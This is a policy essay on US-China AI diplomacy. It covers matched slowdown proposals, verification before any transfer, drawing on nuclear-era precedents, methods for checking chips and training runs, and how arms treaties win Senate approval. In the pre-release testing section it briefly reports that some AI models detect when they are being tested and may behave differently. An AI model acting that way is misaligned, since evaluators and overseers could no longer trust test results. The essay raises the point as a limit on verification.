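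A leader may also be able to take a middle course, with a step that most voters will barely notice but that a powerful group at home dislikes. Officials in Beijing follow American lobbying closely, so they would notice limits that annoyed American AI companies or chipmakers, and voters would not see those limits as a gift to China. It is harder to tell when Xi has taken such a step, because outsiders seldom see which ministry or general has lost an argument.

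### Proposals for a matched slowdown

The most ambitious reciprocal step under discussion in 2026 is for both countries to slow the development of frontier AI together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) set out a plan that begins with one company acting alone. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees, and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits to the pace of progress. The United States and its allies would also try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

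By Osgood's standards this is a good beginning, because the first move was unilateral and public, and outsiders could check it. However, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei also wanted Washington to keep powerful AI chips and the machines that make them out of China, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of foreign data centres. Anthropic had already argued, in a paper on the AI rivalry in 2028, that the United States and its allies should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up, and called this largely a matter of not wasting an existing advantage.

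Amodei had reason to combine the two demands, because a slowdown uses up the American lead and chip controls are supposed to lengthen it. If American companies worked at half speed for a year and Chinese companies did not slow down, the American lead would shrink by about six months. A country one year ahead would still lead by about six months, but a country two months ahead would lose its lead after four months. Chip controls also make the proposal easier to defend in Washington. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his condition that no slowdown may let China overtake.

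Beijing focused mainly on the chips. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance. The state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The same weekend, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article accusing certain countries of using national security as a pretext to restrict others' access to advanced technology. According to The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*, a Russian-language report based on the Washington Post, Chinese state media presented talk of a slowdown as part of a wider American effort to damage China's AI industry.

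Trump rejected the idea too. He called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead, and after the summit he told reporters that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. Bessent had given the practical objection on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", as quoted by the Center for American Progress. Osgood wrote his rules for deadlocks like this, in which each side says it cannot move because the other will not. Nobody has tested whether China would match an American slowdown, because the United States has not offered one. Beijing was responding to a company executive's proposal that came with a demand for tighter controls.

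AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that the United States slow AI development at home and offer China a reciprocal audit of laboratories. It argues that China would have a strong incentive to accept if advanced AI had begun to destabilise society, for example by spreading weapons of mass destruction or causing mass unemployment. That condition matters, because Beijing was not interested in September 2026, under more ordinary circumstances. The blog Continuations argues that both countries would gain from slower progress, because China would have time to build up demand at home and the United States would have time to expand its energy supply. If that is right, each side should be less afraid of being the only one to slow down.

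A slowdown can be split into small steps much more easily than a technology transfer. A month at half speed would shorten the American lead by about two weeks, and if China did not match it, American companies could return to full speed. They would not regain the two weeks, but officials could state the maximum loss in advance. The nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961 is a warning that a government could use a slowdown to prepare a large training run in secret and then start again well ahead.

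*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects gradual, reciprocal steps in favour of one comprehensive deal. A coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous advances, cap the computing power used to train any model, and track AI chips to enforce the cap. According to the paper, the scheme would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but advances in AI would make it less effective. This is a serious objection to Osgood's method of small steps, because each round of building confidence takes time and could leave a harder problem for the next.

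Instead of matching, Sheehan recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country takes precautions because they serve its own security, whatever the other does. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* supports this approach, under which neither country would adopt tests or restrain development only because the other had agreed to do so. Parallel action is easy for a president to defend at home because it gives the rival nothing. It also prevents Beijing from trading safety measures for chips, a deal that Sheehan says the Americans should walk away from. But it suits only precautions worth taking alone, such as better testing. A slowdown that China ignored would reduce the US lead, so its supporters still need some form of matching.

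Amodei's November proposals concentrate on American law, including speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but still wants coordination with China while the US maintains export controls. The Commerce Department closed much of the remote-access gap the same month, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times. The rule took effect the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, but Xi still endorsed cooperation that required very little of China.

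## Verification before anything is handed over

Small steps limit what a government loses when a rival cheats, but the rival still gains something. A stricter rule is to hand over nothing of value until agreed checks have shown that the rival is keeping its promise. A leader who follows this rule can tell opponents at home that the other side has already done its part.

Two weaker arrangements are often mistaken for verification before transfer. In the first, a government hands something over and then checks how the rival uses it, for example by visiting a reactor after selling it. That works for things the seller can stop supplying, such as fuel, but works badly for know-how. In the second, the president certifies to Congress that the rival has behaved well. Certification comes before the transfer, but the president usually wants the deal and may not have inspected anything. The 1985 nuclear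 agreement between the United States and China relied on both arrangements, and it still took almost 13 years to start.

### The frozen nuclear agreement

American companies cannot export reactors, major components or nuclear fuel to a country until the United States has a peaceful-use agreement with it. Talks with China began in 1981, and Ronald Reagan watched officials initial a text in Beijing in April 1984. He sent the agreement to Congress on 24 July 1985, the day after the two governments signed it.

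Members of Congress mainly worried that China was helping Pakistan build a bomb. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* describes how little assurance they had. China had refused international inspection of what it would buy, so the agreement provided only for exchanges of information and visits, on terms to be settled later. China's promises not to spread nuclear weapons were partly oral. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, told a House committee that the American negotiator had reportedly written down his own understanding of Chinese policy while Chinese officials nodded.

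John Glenn, a Democratic senator, proposed a bill requiring verification modelled on the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The administration opposed it, reportedly with the support of Jesse Helms, who would insist on a verification condition for Soviet aid six years later. Congress settled for requiring the president to certify, before any export, that the visits were designed to ensure peaceful use, that China was not breaking an American law against nuclear proliferation, and that Washington could still refuse requests to reprocess American fuel. Congress would then have 30 days in session to object. The Senate passed these terms by voice vote in November 1985, and the House passed them by 307 votes to 112 in December.

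Neither Reagan nor George H. W. Bush made the required certification. After the Tiananmen killings of 1989, Congress demanded a further certification that China had given clear assurances against helping other countries acquire nuclear weapons. Bill Clinton signed the certifications on 12 January 1998, and the review period ended on 18 March without Congress passing a law to stop him.

China's conduct had changed in the meantime. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, promised in 1996 not to assist nuclear facilities outside international safeguards, and issued export controls in 1997. It also cancelled the transfer of a uranium plant to Iran. Several of these moves came shortly before Jiang Zemin's state visit to Washington in October 1997, where the White House wanted the certification to be a centrepiece. The freeze probably gave Beijing a reason to act, though China also wanted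 American reactors and a successful summit.

Clinton did not claim to have verified all this by inspection. In *Letter to Congressional Leaders on the China-United States Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, Clinton (1998) certified that the visits had been "designed to be effective", using the statute's wording. The visits let American officials confirm how China used equipment, but only after it had arrived. The memorandum setting out the visits had awaited signature since June 1987, and the two governments signed it seven weeks after the congressional review ended. For China's promise not to help others build a bomb, Clinton relied on Chinese statements, policies and actions.

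Many members of Congress were not persuaded. In July 1997, 62 of them had urged Clinton not to certify, and in November the House voted 393 to 29 to lengthen the review to 120 days. But stopping the agreement required a new law, which Clinton could have vetoed. Westinghouse and other companies were also lobbying for a share of a market worth as much as $50 billion. In the Senate, the procedure made more difference than the certification, because the agreement would now begin if senators did nothing.

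The Energy Department kept holding up licences for American technology, 16 of them by April 2000, because China would not give a blanket promise not to pass it on. Westinghouse signed a contract for four reactors in 2007 and agreed to teach Chinese companies to build them. When the nuclear cooperation agreement came up for renewal in 2015, Marco Rubio and Tom Cotton introduced a Senate resolution against the new version, but the Senate never acted on it. The arrangement lasted through five presidencies, but it involved a delay that would hardly be workable for frontier AI, because developers replace their best models within months.

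### A nuclear blast at each other's test site

In 1988, American and Soviet scientists carried out a direct check related to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. The treaty, signed in July 1974, banned underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both governments said they would respect the limit, but the United States did not ratify the treaty for 16 years.

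Much of the argument was about how to measure the size of Soviet tests. American seismologists estimated it from tremors recorded abroad, but the rock under Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site, carries tremors better than the rock in Nevada. A formula based on Nevada tests could therefore make a legal Soviet test look like a violation. The Reagan administration rejected the treaty over verification and began negotiating new verification rules in 1987, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*.

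The Americans preferred a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into the ground close to the bomb, the shock wave crushes it, and they calculate the size of the explosion from how fast the cable shortens. The Soviets had objected that working so close to a test would let Americans spy on their nuclear secrets, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reported. In 1987 specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats, and the two sides decided to settle the question by experiment, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*.

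Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to the experiment at their Washington summit that December, according to a White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988). Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and Americans measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The White House said that day that the American method had proved effective and unintrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). The Nevada explosion cost $25 million, within the usual range for a test there.

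Negotiators finished the new rules in June 1990. On 14 September the Senate's intelligence committee published *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty*. Eleven days later the Senate approved the treaty unanimously, by 98 to 0 according to The Reagan Vision's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)* page. The treaty took effect in December, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017) attributes this to the success of the experiment.

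The experiment only partly explains why the Senate approved the treaty. By September 1990 the Cold War was ending, a Republican president was asking for approval, and the treaty set a limit that both countries already claimed to respect. But the experiment did remove the objection that the treaty's opponents had relied on.

| | US-China nuclear agreement | Threshold Test Ban Treaty |
|---|---|---|
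| Signed | July 1985 | July 1974 |
| Put into practice | March 1998 | December 1990 |
| Who did the checking | The president and his agencies | Scientists from both countries, with instruments |
| What they checked | China's policies and record on nuclear exports | Whether the measuring methods worked |
| What the Senate did | Attached conditions in 1985, took no action in 1998 | Approved unanimously |

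The 1988 experiment showed that the instruments worked, before either side had to depend on them, though it did not prove that Moscow had kept to the limit. Most of the 16-year delay came before the two governments agreed at the summit to try it. The second blast took place nine months after that agreement, and the Senate voted two years later.

### When inspection reveals too much

The Soviet complaint about spying is an example of a general problem that Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call the transparency-security trade-off. Inspection has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but whatever else it reveals may help the other side win a war or an arms race. If one side needs more inspection to be reassured than the other can safely allow, no deal is possible, even when both would benefit from one.

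They set this out in a formal model. Suppose that a cheating state has a probability p of finishing its secret weapon before the next check, and that inspectors catch an unfinished attempt with probability d. A finished weapon soon becomes known as well, so the state loses the rewards of the deal with probability p + d(1 − p). If R is the value of those rewards, G the gain from having the weapon and c the cost of the attempt, then, leaving out the discount on future gains, cheating does not pay as long as:

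(p + d(1 − p)) × R ≥ p × G − c

Suppose the rewards are worth 20, the weapon 100 and the resources used in the attempt 1. The detection rate inspectors need then depends heavily on how quickly a cheater can finish the weapon.

| Chance of finishing before the next check | Detection rate needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|
| 5% | 16% |
| 10% | 39% |
| 20% | 94% |

These illustrative figures show that inspection doesn't have to be perfect, but that a deal can fail if the inspected state can't safely allow enough of it. If the inspections it could safely allow caught at most 60% of attempts, a deal would be possible in the first two rows but not in the third.

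Coe and Vaynman test the idea on three periods. After the Gulf War, Iraq had ended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. The office that hid the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, the CIA had penetrated inspection teams, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as proof that he had weapons. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but never agreed on air or land forces. Inspecting those forces would have exposed how badly prepared Britain was, and the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard".

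In the early 1980s, during talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". American officials then realised that they could not accept such inspections themselves, because Soviet inspectors would see stealth technology and industrial secrets. The eventual treaty allowed intrusive but limited inspections. At one factory, the Americans installed a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

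Coe and Vaynman go further and argue that domestic politics is an obstacle to arms control only because of this trade-off. They say hawks object because the rival won't accept inspections strict enough to satisfy them. The unanimous vote of 1990 fits that view well, but the Iran nuclear deal fits it less well, since Donald Trump left the deal while inspectors were still reporting compliance and objected to its terms. Coe and Vaynman also point out that the deal provided for close inspection of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases, where inspectors might have identified targets for a future attack. Critics blamed the negotiators for that gap, but stricter inspection might have prevented any deal.

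### What could be checked in AI

The trade-off is milder when the thing to be limited is large, slow to make and unlike civilian goods, and when few other secrets are kept near it. AI meets only some of these conditions. The chips and buildings are physical and fairly easy to count. But the same chips have civilian and military uses, and a data centre that trains a frontier model also holds the model, its training data and other customers' files. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections of civilian companies' sites to carry less risk than inspections of military bases. That may not hold for frontier AI, because the company's trade secret is also a strategic secret.

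*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 survey by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, identified six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work: security features built into chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to chips, and three methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not faced serious attempts to defeat them.

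Chips are the best place to start because a few factories make nearly all the advanced ones, but it is hard to know where they go. In 2025, Singapore prosecuted men for allegedly misleading Dell and Supermicro about the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. One way to check a chip's location is for a computer at a known place to send it a coded question and time the answer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the signal gets there and back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer without copying its secret key.

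By late 2025 Nvidia had built optional software of this kind. The method reveals little beyond a chip's rough location, but Beijing objected even to that. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged back doors in the H20, after American politicians had called for tracking. Washington also learns nothing from this method about chips made in China unless Beijing agrees to build in the same feature.

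Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission. If a chip with its cooling and supporting equipment uses about 1.5 kilowatts, 100,000 of them need 150 megawatts, along with substations and cooling plant that are hard to hide. But satellites cannot show what the machines are computing, and small sites can matter. The Chinese company DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips, which at 1.5 kilowatts each would draw about 3 megawatts, too little to stand out. V3 was the basis of the R1 model that alarmed American investors in January 2025.

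Training runs are harder to check than buildings. In one proposal, a developer keeps a log of the training, with regular snapshots of the model. An inspector picks stretches of the log at random, repeats the computation and checks whether the result matches the next snapshot. If 5% of the logged work is false, 60 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false stretch (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The checks cannot find a run on undeclared chips, so this method depends on an accurate chip count.

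An inspector who repeats the work would also see the model and the data, so researchers have suggested repeating it on a neutral cluster that both sides have examined and that reports only whether the results match. This would be the AI counterpart of the missile sensor. A simpler device could help distinguish training from answering customers' questions by measuring how much data passes between groups of chips, without reading any of it. Training a large model across thousands of chips usually needs far more of this traffic. There is no public record of two rival states trying either method on a frontier system.

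Pre-release testing looks like the most mature verification method, since American developers already let government specialists test models before release. But a test shows only how one version of a model behaved under certain conditions. The developer could release a different version afterwards, so inspectors would need a cryptographic fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes if anything in the model does. Some models also detect when they are being tested and may behave differently. Chinese testers with enough access to find dangerous abilities in an American model could also copy some of those abilities, and their questions would show the Americans what Chinese specialists know about weapons.

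| What to check | Method | State of the method in 2026 | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records and timed location checks | Usable now for cooperative owners, weak against smugglers and Chinese-made chips | Roughly where the chips are |
| Data centres | Satellite images and power use | In use now for large sites | Little beyond what a rival can already see |
| Training runs | Repeating samples of the logged work, or measuring traffic between chips | Research and prototypes | The model and its data, unless a neutral system hides them |
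| Pre-release testing | Outside testers with access to the model | Routine at home, untried between rivals | The model's abilities and the testers' knowledge of weapons |

The verification methods that work today reveal little and also prove little about what a laboratory is doing. Methods that could show compliance with a limit on training either don't exist yet or expose the model. For the next few years, then, a government that insisted on checking first could check chips and large buildings, but would have to take most claims about training on trust. Better methods will have to exist before a government can make a deal conditional on them, so it matters that Bucknall and colleagues, as described earlier, found verification research fairly safe for rivals to share.

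### If Beijing signs and cheats

Some American analysts think that verification could never be good enough. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that Beijing wants an AI agreement because it "intends to cheat". They say American courts would make American companies obey, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. They add that China is behind, so an agreement that slowed everyone else would help it catch up. They call meaningful verification "almost impossible", since the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign "with no inspectable change in inventory". According to a note at the end of the paper, Claude 4.7, an Anthropic model, largely wrote the section containing this claim, which has to be judged on its merits either way.

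The point about courts is strong, and it also supports verifying first. If courts can hold Washington to its promises but not Beijing, Washington should not be bound until it has seen some Chinese compliance.

The claim that AI agreements can't be verified is right for promises about use, because no inspector could confirm that a Chinese ministry never uses a model for phishing. A promise not to train above a certain size, or to declare every large cluster, is easier to check because it concerns machines that take up space and use electricity. Dodge and Hochberg say that computing power is not open to inspection or ceilings, but they also want the United States to enforce strict controls on hardware, cloud access and "the chips already in the wild". To do that, American officials would have to find out who has the chips and who is using them, which is most of what an inspector would want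 to know. Dodge and Hochberg could fairly answer that export controls don't need China's consent. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, they prefer monitoring that one side can do alone, but the battleship treaties show that an agreement can rest on such monitoring too.

The evidence of Chinese compliance is stronger for uranium than for dual-use goods. Australia, which sells uranium to China under its own agreement, reported that it could account for all of it in 2013 and that none had gone to non-peaceful uses. But in 2015 the US Defense Intelligence Agency expected China to remain a source of dual-use goods for the weapons programmes of countries such as Iran and North Korea. American officials attributed this largely to companies that the government controlled poorly or did not try hard enough to control. China's record on dual-use goods is probably the better guide for AI, because chips and software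 move through many private hands, whereas uranium is measured and audited.

A deal with a rival that means to cheat can still be worthwhile if the other side catches the cheating soon enough. If China secretly ignored an agreement to slow to half speed and Washington took three months to notice, the American lead would shrink by about six weeks. A country with only a two-month lead should want much better monitoring before it starts to slow down. In a 2026 book, Vaynman finds that states have sometimes taken a calculated risk on agreements with intensive verification even when they expected deception, usually when political change had made the rival's intentions uncertain.

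Acting on a violation is harder for Washington than catching one. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish defence think tank, argues that American governments are usually "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations because they want to protect the process. Dodge and Hochberg cite Versailles, where the Allies knew that Germany was breaking the treaty but took no effective action. If Trump's explanation was right, the delay in cutting off Megaspeed is a recent example of the same reluctance.

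Checking first helps with this problem because it changes what happens when officials do nothing. If a benefit is already flowing, someone in Washington has to decide to stop it and take the blame for the quarrel that follows. Under the 1985 nuclear law, no exports could begin until a president signed, so caution, distraction and bad relations held them back for 12 years. This protection ends once the benefit has been handed over, and a long agreement would still need someone willing to act.

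### Demanding verification in order to refuse

That default also lets a president or senator who does not want a deal use the rule to block one, by asking for inspections that the rival will never accept and then blaming the rival for refusing. Critics of the Reagan and Bush administrations said this had happened in the testing dispute. They argued that the measurement problem was never the main obstacle, and that the administrations used it to put off talks on banning all nuclear tests because they wanted to develop new warheads. Scientists dealt with the problem quickly after 1987, which lends that view some support.

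A demand for verification can also amount to a refusal, even if nobody intends it. American officials seem to have sincerely wanted inspections of Soviet missile plants at any time and place, until they considered Soviet inspectors arriving at American plants. Likewise, a senator who demands access to Chinese laboratories, as some did in 2026 when they called for verification, should be ready to say whether Chinese inspectors could enter an Anthropic or OpenAI data centre on the same terms. If the answer is no, the demand needs to be smaller. The government would probably also need the companies' consent or a new law to let the inspectors in.

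It also matters whether the side making the demand says what evidence would be enough and helps to produce it. Reagan's officials named their method and then let Soviet scientists test it on an American bomb. The 1985 nuclear law set conditions but let the president alone decide whether and when they had been met, so China could not know how much would satisfy Washington, though this did little harm while neither side was in a hurry.

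Requiring verification first makes no sense for some kinds of AI cooperation. Nobody can verify a warning about an accident before it arrives, and a government that insisted on inspecting Chinese laboratories before opening the incident channel would lose a line of communication that is easy to maintain and gain nothing in return. Verifying first is worth the delay when the benefit is valuable and hard to take back, as with large chip sales or test methods that reveal how to build dangerous abilities. A matched slowdown is a different case, because neither side hands anything over and the checks have to continue as long as the slowdown lasts.

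Washington and Beijing could test the verification instruments now, before they have to rely on them, as Washington and Moscow did in 1988. Each could run a small, unimportant training job on its own soil with the other's measuring equipment attached, then compare the readings with the developer's log. Neither side would have to reveal a frontier model, and the specialists would learn how easily the equipment can be fooled. If the equipment failed, senators would know before they had to vote.

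## Winning over the legislature and both parties

Most senators would ask a colleague who knew the subject whether the deal was safe, rather than study the results of a verification trial themselves. In 1979, when the Senate was considering a nuclear arms treaty, Lawton Chiles, a Florida Democrat, told a reporter that the subject hurt his head and that senators without time to master it looked for somebody they could trust. In *The Ratification Premium*, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) use this habit to explain the politics of arms control.

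Presidents with a reputation for toughness seem to get deals with a rival approved more easily than presidents who seem soft. Three political scientists argue that a soft president, or dove, can often succeed too, but has to grant more in side payments, which are concessions on other issues in return for support for a deal. The extra concessions a dove has to make are called the ratification premium. The best person to offer them to is an endorser, a legislator with expert standing whose support colleagues take as a sign that a deal is safe.

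### Why a paid endorsement still counts

In their model, a president proposes that his country and a rival both cut their arms, and the rival accepts if the president offers enough. An endorser in the Senate then supports the treaty or declines to, and the senator whose vote decides the outcome approves or rejects it. The president and the endorser know whether the rival will keep its promise, while the deciding senator can only estimate how likely that is.

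All three Americans value the outcome by the same formula:

(1 − m) + g × m/(m + f)

Here m is the share of national resources that the United States spends on its military, and f is the rival's share. The first part is what the United States has left for everything else. The second part is the American share of what the two states are competing over, multiplied by g, which measures how much a person cares about it. Hawks have a high g and doves a low one.

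Suppose that both states start at 0.2 and a treaty would cut both to 0.1.

| Outcome | Dove (g = 0.45) | Hawk (g = 1.8) |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1.025 | 1.7 |
| Treaty, and the rival complies | 1.125 | 1.8 |
| Treaty, and the rival stays at 0.2 | 1.05 | 1.5 |

The dove gains even if the rival cheats, because he saves 0.1 and loses influence worth only 0.075 to him. The hawk saves the same 0.1 but loses influence worth 0.3. (The published proofs assume that the United States starts with more arms than the rival. Equal starting levels keep the arithmetic simple and don't change the comparison.)

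If a hawkish president signs the treaty, senators can infer that the rival will comply, because signing a treaty the rival would break would leave the president worse off. The American saying that only Nixon could go to China rests on this logic, since Richard Nixon had built his career on anti-communism before his 1972 visit. A dovish president would sign whether or not the rival would comply, so senators learn nothing about compliance from his signature. A deciding senator with a g of 1.8 gains 0.1 if the rival complies and loses 0.2 if it cheats, so she should vote yes only if she thinks the chance of compliance is above two-thirds.

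Even an endorser who takes a side payment can settle the deciding senator's doubts. Suppose the endorser also has a g of 1.8, belongs to the other party, and values denying the president a victory at 0.15. If he knows the rival will comply, the treaty is worth 0.1 to him, so a side payment of 0.05 is enough to win his support. If he knows the rival will cheat, he needs 0.35. When the president openly offers 0.1 and the endorser accepts, his colleagues can conclude that the rival will comply, because he would have refused that amount for a bad treaty. In the appendix where Kreps and colleagues prove the general result, the deciding senator rejects a treaty whose endorser received 0.35 or more, since that much could have bought his support for a bad one.

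The concession that wins an endorsement has to be public, and colleagues must believe that the endorser knows the facts. It also helps if the concession concerns defence. A favour on an unrelated subject looks like a bribe and undermines the claim that the package is safe, whereas more spending on weapons outside the treaty can look prudent. A dove's treaty may therefore reduce total military effort by much less than its headline figures.

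Hawks seem to have an advantage with the public as well. In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) found in survey experiments that hawkish leaders are better placed at home than dovish ones to begin reconciling with an enemy. This advantage should help most when a leader announces a deal. It probably matters less in the Senate, because voters rarely follow the details. Just before the Senate voted on a nuclear treaty with Russia in December 2010, most Americans supported it, but 83% told the Pew Research Center that they had heard little or nothing about it.

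### Four arms agreements and their price

Kreps and colleagues test the theory on two pairs of agreements, each pair with one Republican and one Democratic president.

Nixon's 1972 SALT I agreements limited missile defences and froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The Soviet Union kept more missiles than the United States, which made the agreements easy to criticise. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted new weapons in return for their support, and Nixon agreed to fund the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. His adviser Henry Kissinger later said that the administration was "determined to do" this anyway. Henry Jackson, a Washington Democrat and the Senate's leading hawk, settled for a demand that the next treaty set equal limits. The Senate approved both agreements by 88 votes to 2.

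Jimmy Carter signed the next treaty, SALT II, in June 1979. He had spoken in his inaugural address of eliminating nuclear weapons, and he had cancelled the B-1 bomber. His officials courted Jackson by giving a general close to him a place on the negotiating team. The general resigned just before the signing, and Jackson compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. The officials then hoped for support from Howard Baker, the Republican leader, but he was planning to run for president and came out against the treaty.

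That left Sam Nunn, the Georgia Democrat who would later sponsor the aid for destroying Soviet weapons. He wanted defence spending to rise by 4 to 5% a year after inflation, while Carter had asked for 3%. Carter resisted for months, partly because the left of his party objected, and announced about 4% on 12 December. Two weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside. The historian Dan Caldwell thinks the Senate would have approved it if it had voted in mid or late August. Bargaining over the defence increase was one reason for the delay, along with a scare about Soviet troops in Cuba, so a dove who seeks hawks' votes may have to accept delay as well as higher spending.

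George W. Bush had a far easier time winning Senate approval for the Moscow Treaty of 2002, which limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed long-range warheads. The treaty had no inspection rules of its own and did not require either side to destroy any warheads. John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat, called it as flimsy a treaty as the Senate had ever considered, but the Senate voted down his proposal to strengthen the treaty and then approved it unanimously.

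Barack Obama's New START treaty of 2010 limited deployed strategic warheads to 1,550 and added new inspections. He needed at least nine Republican votes for Senate approval. Republican senators left the bargaining to Jon Kyl of Arizona, a long-standing opponent of arms control, and the administration contacted him at least thirty times. It promised $80 billion over ten years to modernise the nuclear arsenal, and raised this to about $85 billion after Republicans made gains in the midterm elections. Kyl came out against the treaty anyway. The administration kept its funding offer in place, won over Bob Corker, a Tennessee Republican, and recruited former Republican secretaries of state to speak for the treaty.

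| Agreement | President | Main price of support | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | Nixon, Republican | Weapons he already wanted | 88–2 |
| SALT II (1979) | Carter, Democrat | Defence spending growth of about 4% | None |
| Moscow Treaty (2002) | Bush, Republican | Almost nothing | 95–0 |
| New START (2010) | Obama, Democrat | About $85 billion for nuclear weapons | 71–26 |

The pattern fits the theory, but the pairs differ in more than the president's reputation. Russia invaded Georgia between the third agreement and the fourth, and New START's inspection rules gave senators much more to argue about. Nunn's voting record also puts him slightly to the left of the deciding senator, so he was not quite the hawkish endorser the model describes. Senators' statements at the time are better evidence. Jeff Sessions, an Alabama Republican, expressed the doubt the model predicts about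 an agreement signed by a dove when he argued that a president who wanted a world without nuclear weapons would not negotiate well in a tense situation.

Side payments can outlast the deal they helped to pass. New START expired in February 2026, but the United States is still modernising its arsenal. A president can also win support by leaving things out of the deal. Miller (1984) argues in *Politics over Promise* that Nixon did not pursue a ban on missiles with several independently aimed warheads partly because the Pentagon opposed it and he thought winning its support would require conceding too much. Over the following decade the number of deployed American warheads doubled and the Soviet number tripled. Advocates of a deal have to ask whether it is still worth having after the concessions needed to satisfy the hawks.

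### From the 1963 test ban to the 1999 defeat

John F. Kennedy made both kinds of payment in 1963. He wanted to ban all nuclear tests, Miller writes, but could not persuade the Joint Chiefs and believed that the Senate would refuse a treaty without their support. He therefore accepted a ban that left underground tests legal. The chiefs backed even this on condition that the government adopt four safeguards:

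- an active programme of underground testing;
- modern nuclear weapons laboratories that could keep their scientists;
- the ability to resume tests in the atmosphere quickly;
- better means of detecting Soviet tests.

Kennedy confirmed these promises in a letter to both parties' Senate leaders, and the Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, read it aloud to his colleagues. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September 1963, with 83% of voting Democrats and 76% of voting Republicans in favour. Each safeguard addressed a military objection, and senators could read all of them before they voted. But together the safeguards helped ensure that the treaty did little to slow weapons development. Two decades later, Miller concluded that it had protected the environment without much constraining either superpower's nuclear programme.

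After SALT II failed, the Senate tried involving its members earlier. In 1985 the leaders of both parties set up an observer group of about a dozen senators, including Nunn and Richard Lugar, who followed the new arms talks in Geneva and received confidential briefings. Senators who might later endorse a treaty could learn the subject and raise objections while negotiators could still change the text. The Senate approved the resulting treaty on intermediate-range missiles by 93 votes to 5 in May 1988, but only after the two governments had resolved disagreements about inspection that senators had noticed.

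We can't say how much the observer group contributed, because Ronald Reagan was a hawk and would probably have won the vote without it. Kreps and colleagues also point out that a senator who helps to shape a deal can't commit to stopping there, and may ask for more once the president has signed. Even so, an observer group is an easy precaution that takes a few trips and briefings and gives some senators a reason to defend the result.

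In the late 1990s, the Senate approved a treaty banning chemical weapons but rejected one banning all nuclear tests. *An Invitation to Struggle* (Bower, 2008) compares the two cases, which is useful because both were arms control treaties backed by Bill Clinton, and the same party controlled the Senate each time.

The chemical weapons treaty should have been easy to ratify, because Republican administrations had negotiated it, the Joint Chiefs supported it, and the United States was already destroying its chemical weapons under its own law. But Clinton's officials assumed they had the votes and hardly campaigned. In September 1996 Bob Dole, who was running for president against Clinton, wrote to Trent Lott, the Senate Republican leader, expressing doubts about the treaty. Moderate Republicans became reluctant to support it, and the administration withdrew the treaty two days before the scheduled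 vote.

In 1997 Clinton personally led the campaign for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Retired military chiefs spoke for the treaty, and the chemical manufacturers' association, whose members would have faced trade penalties if the United States stayed out, pressed undecided senators to approve it. Lugar lobbied his fellow Republicans, and the White House made concessions to Jesse Helms, who had held the treaty up as chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee. Dole and Lott came to support it, and the Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26.

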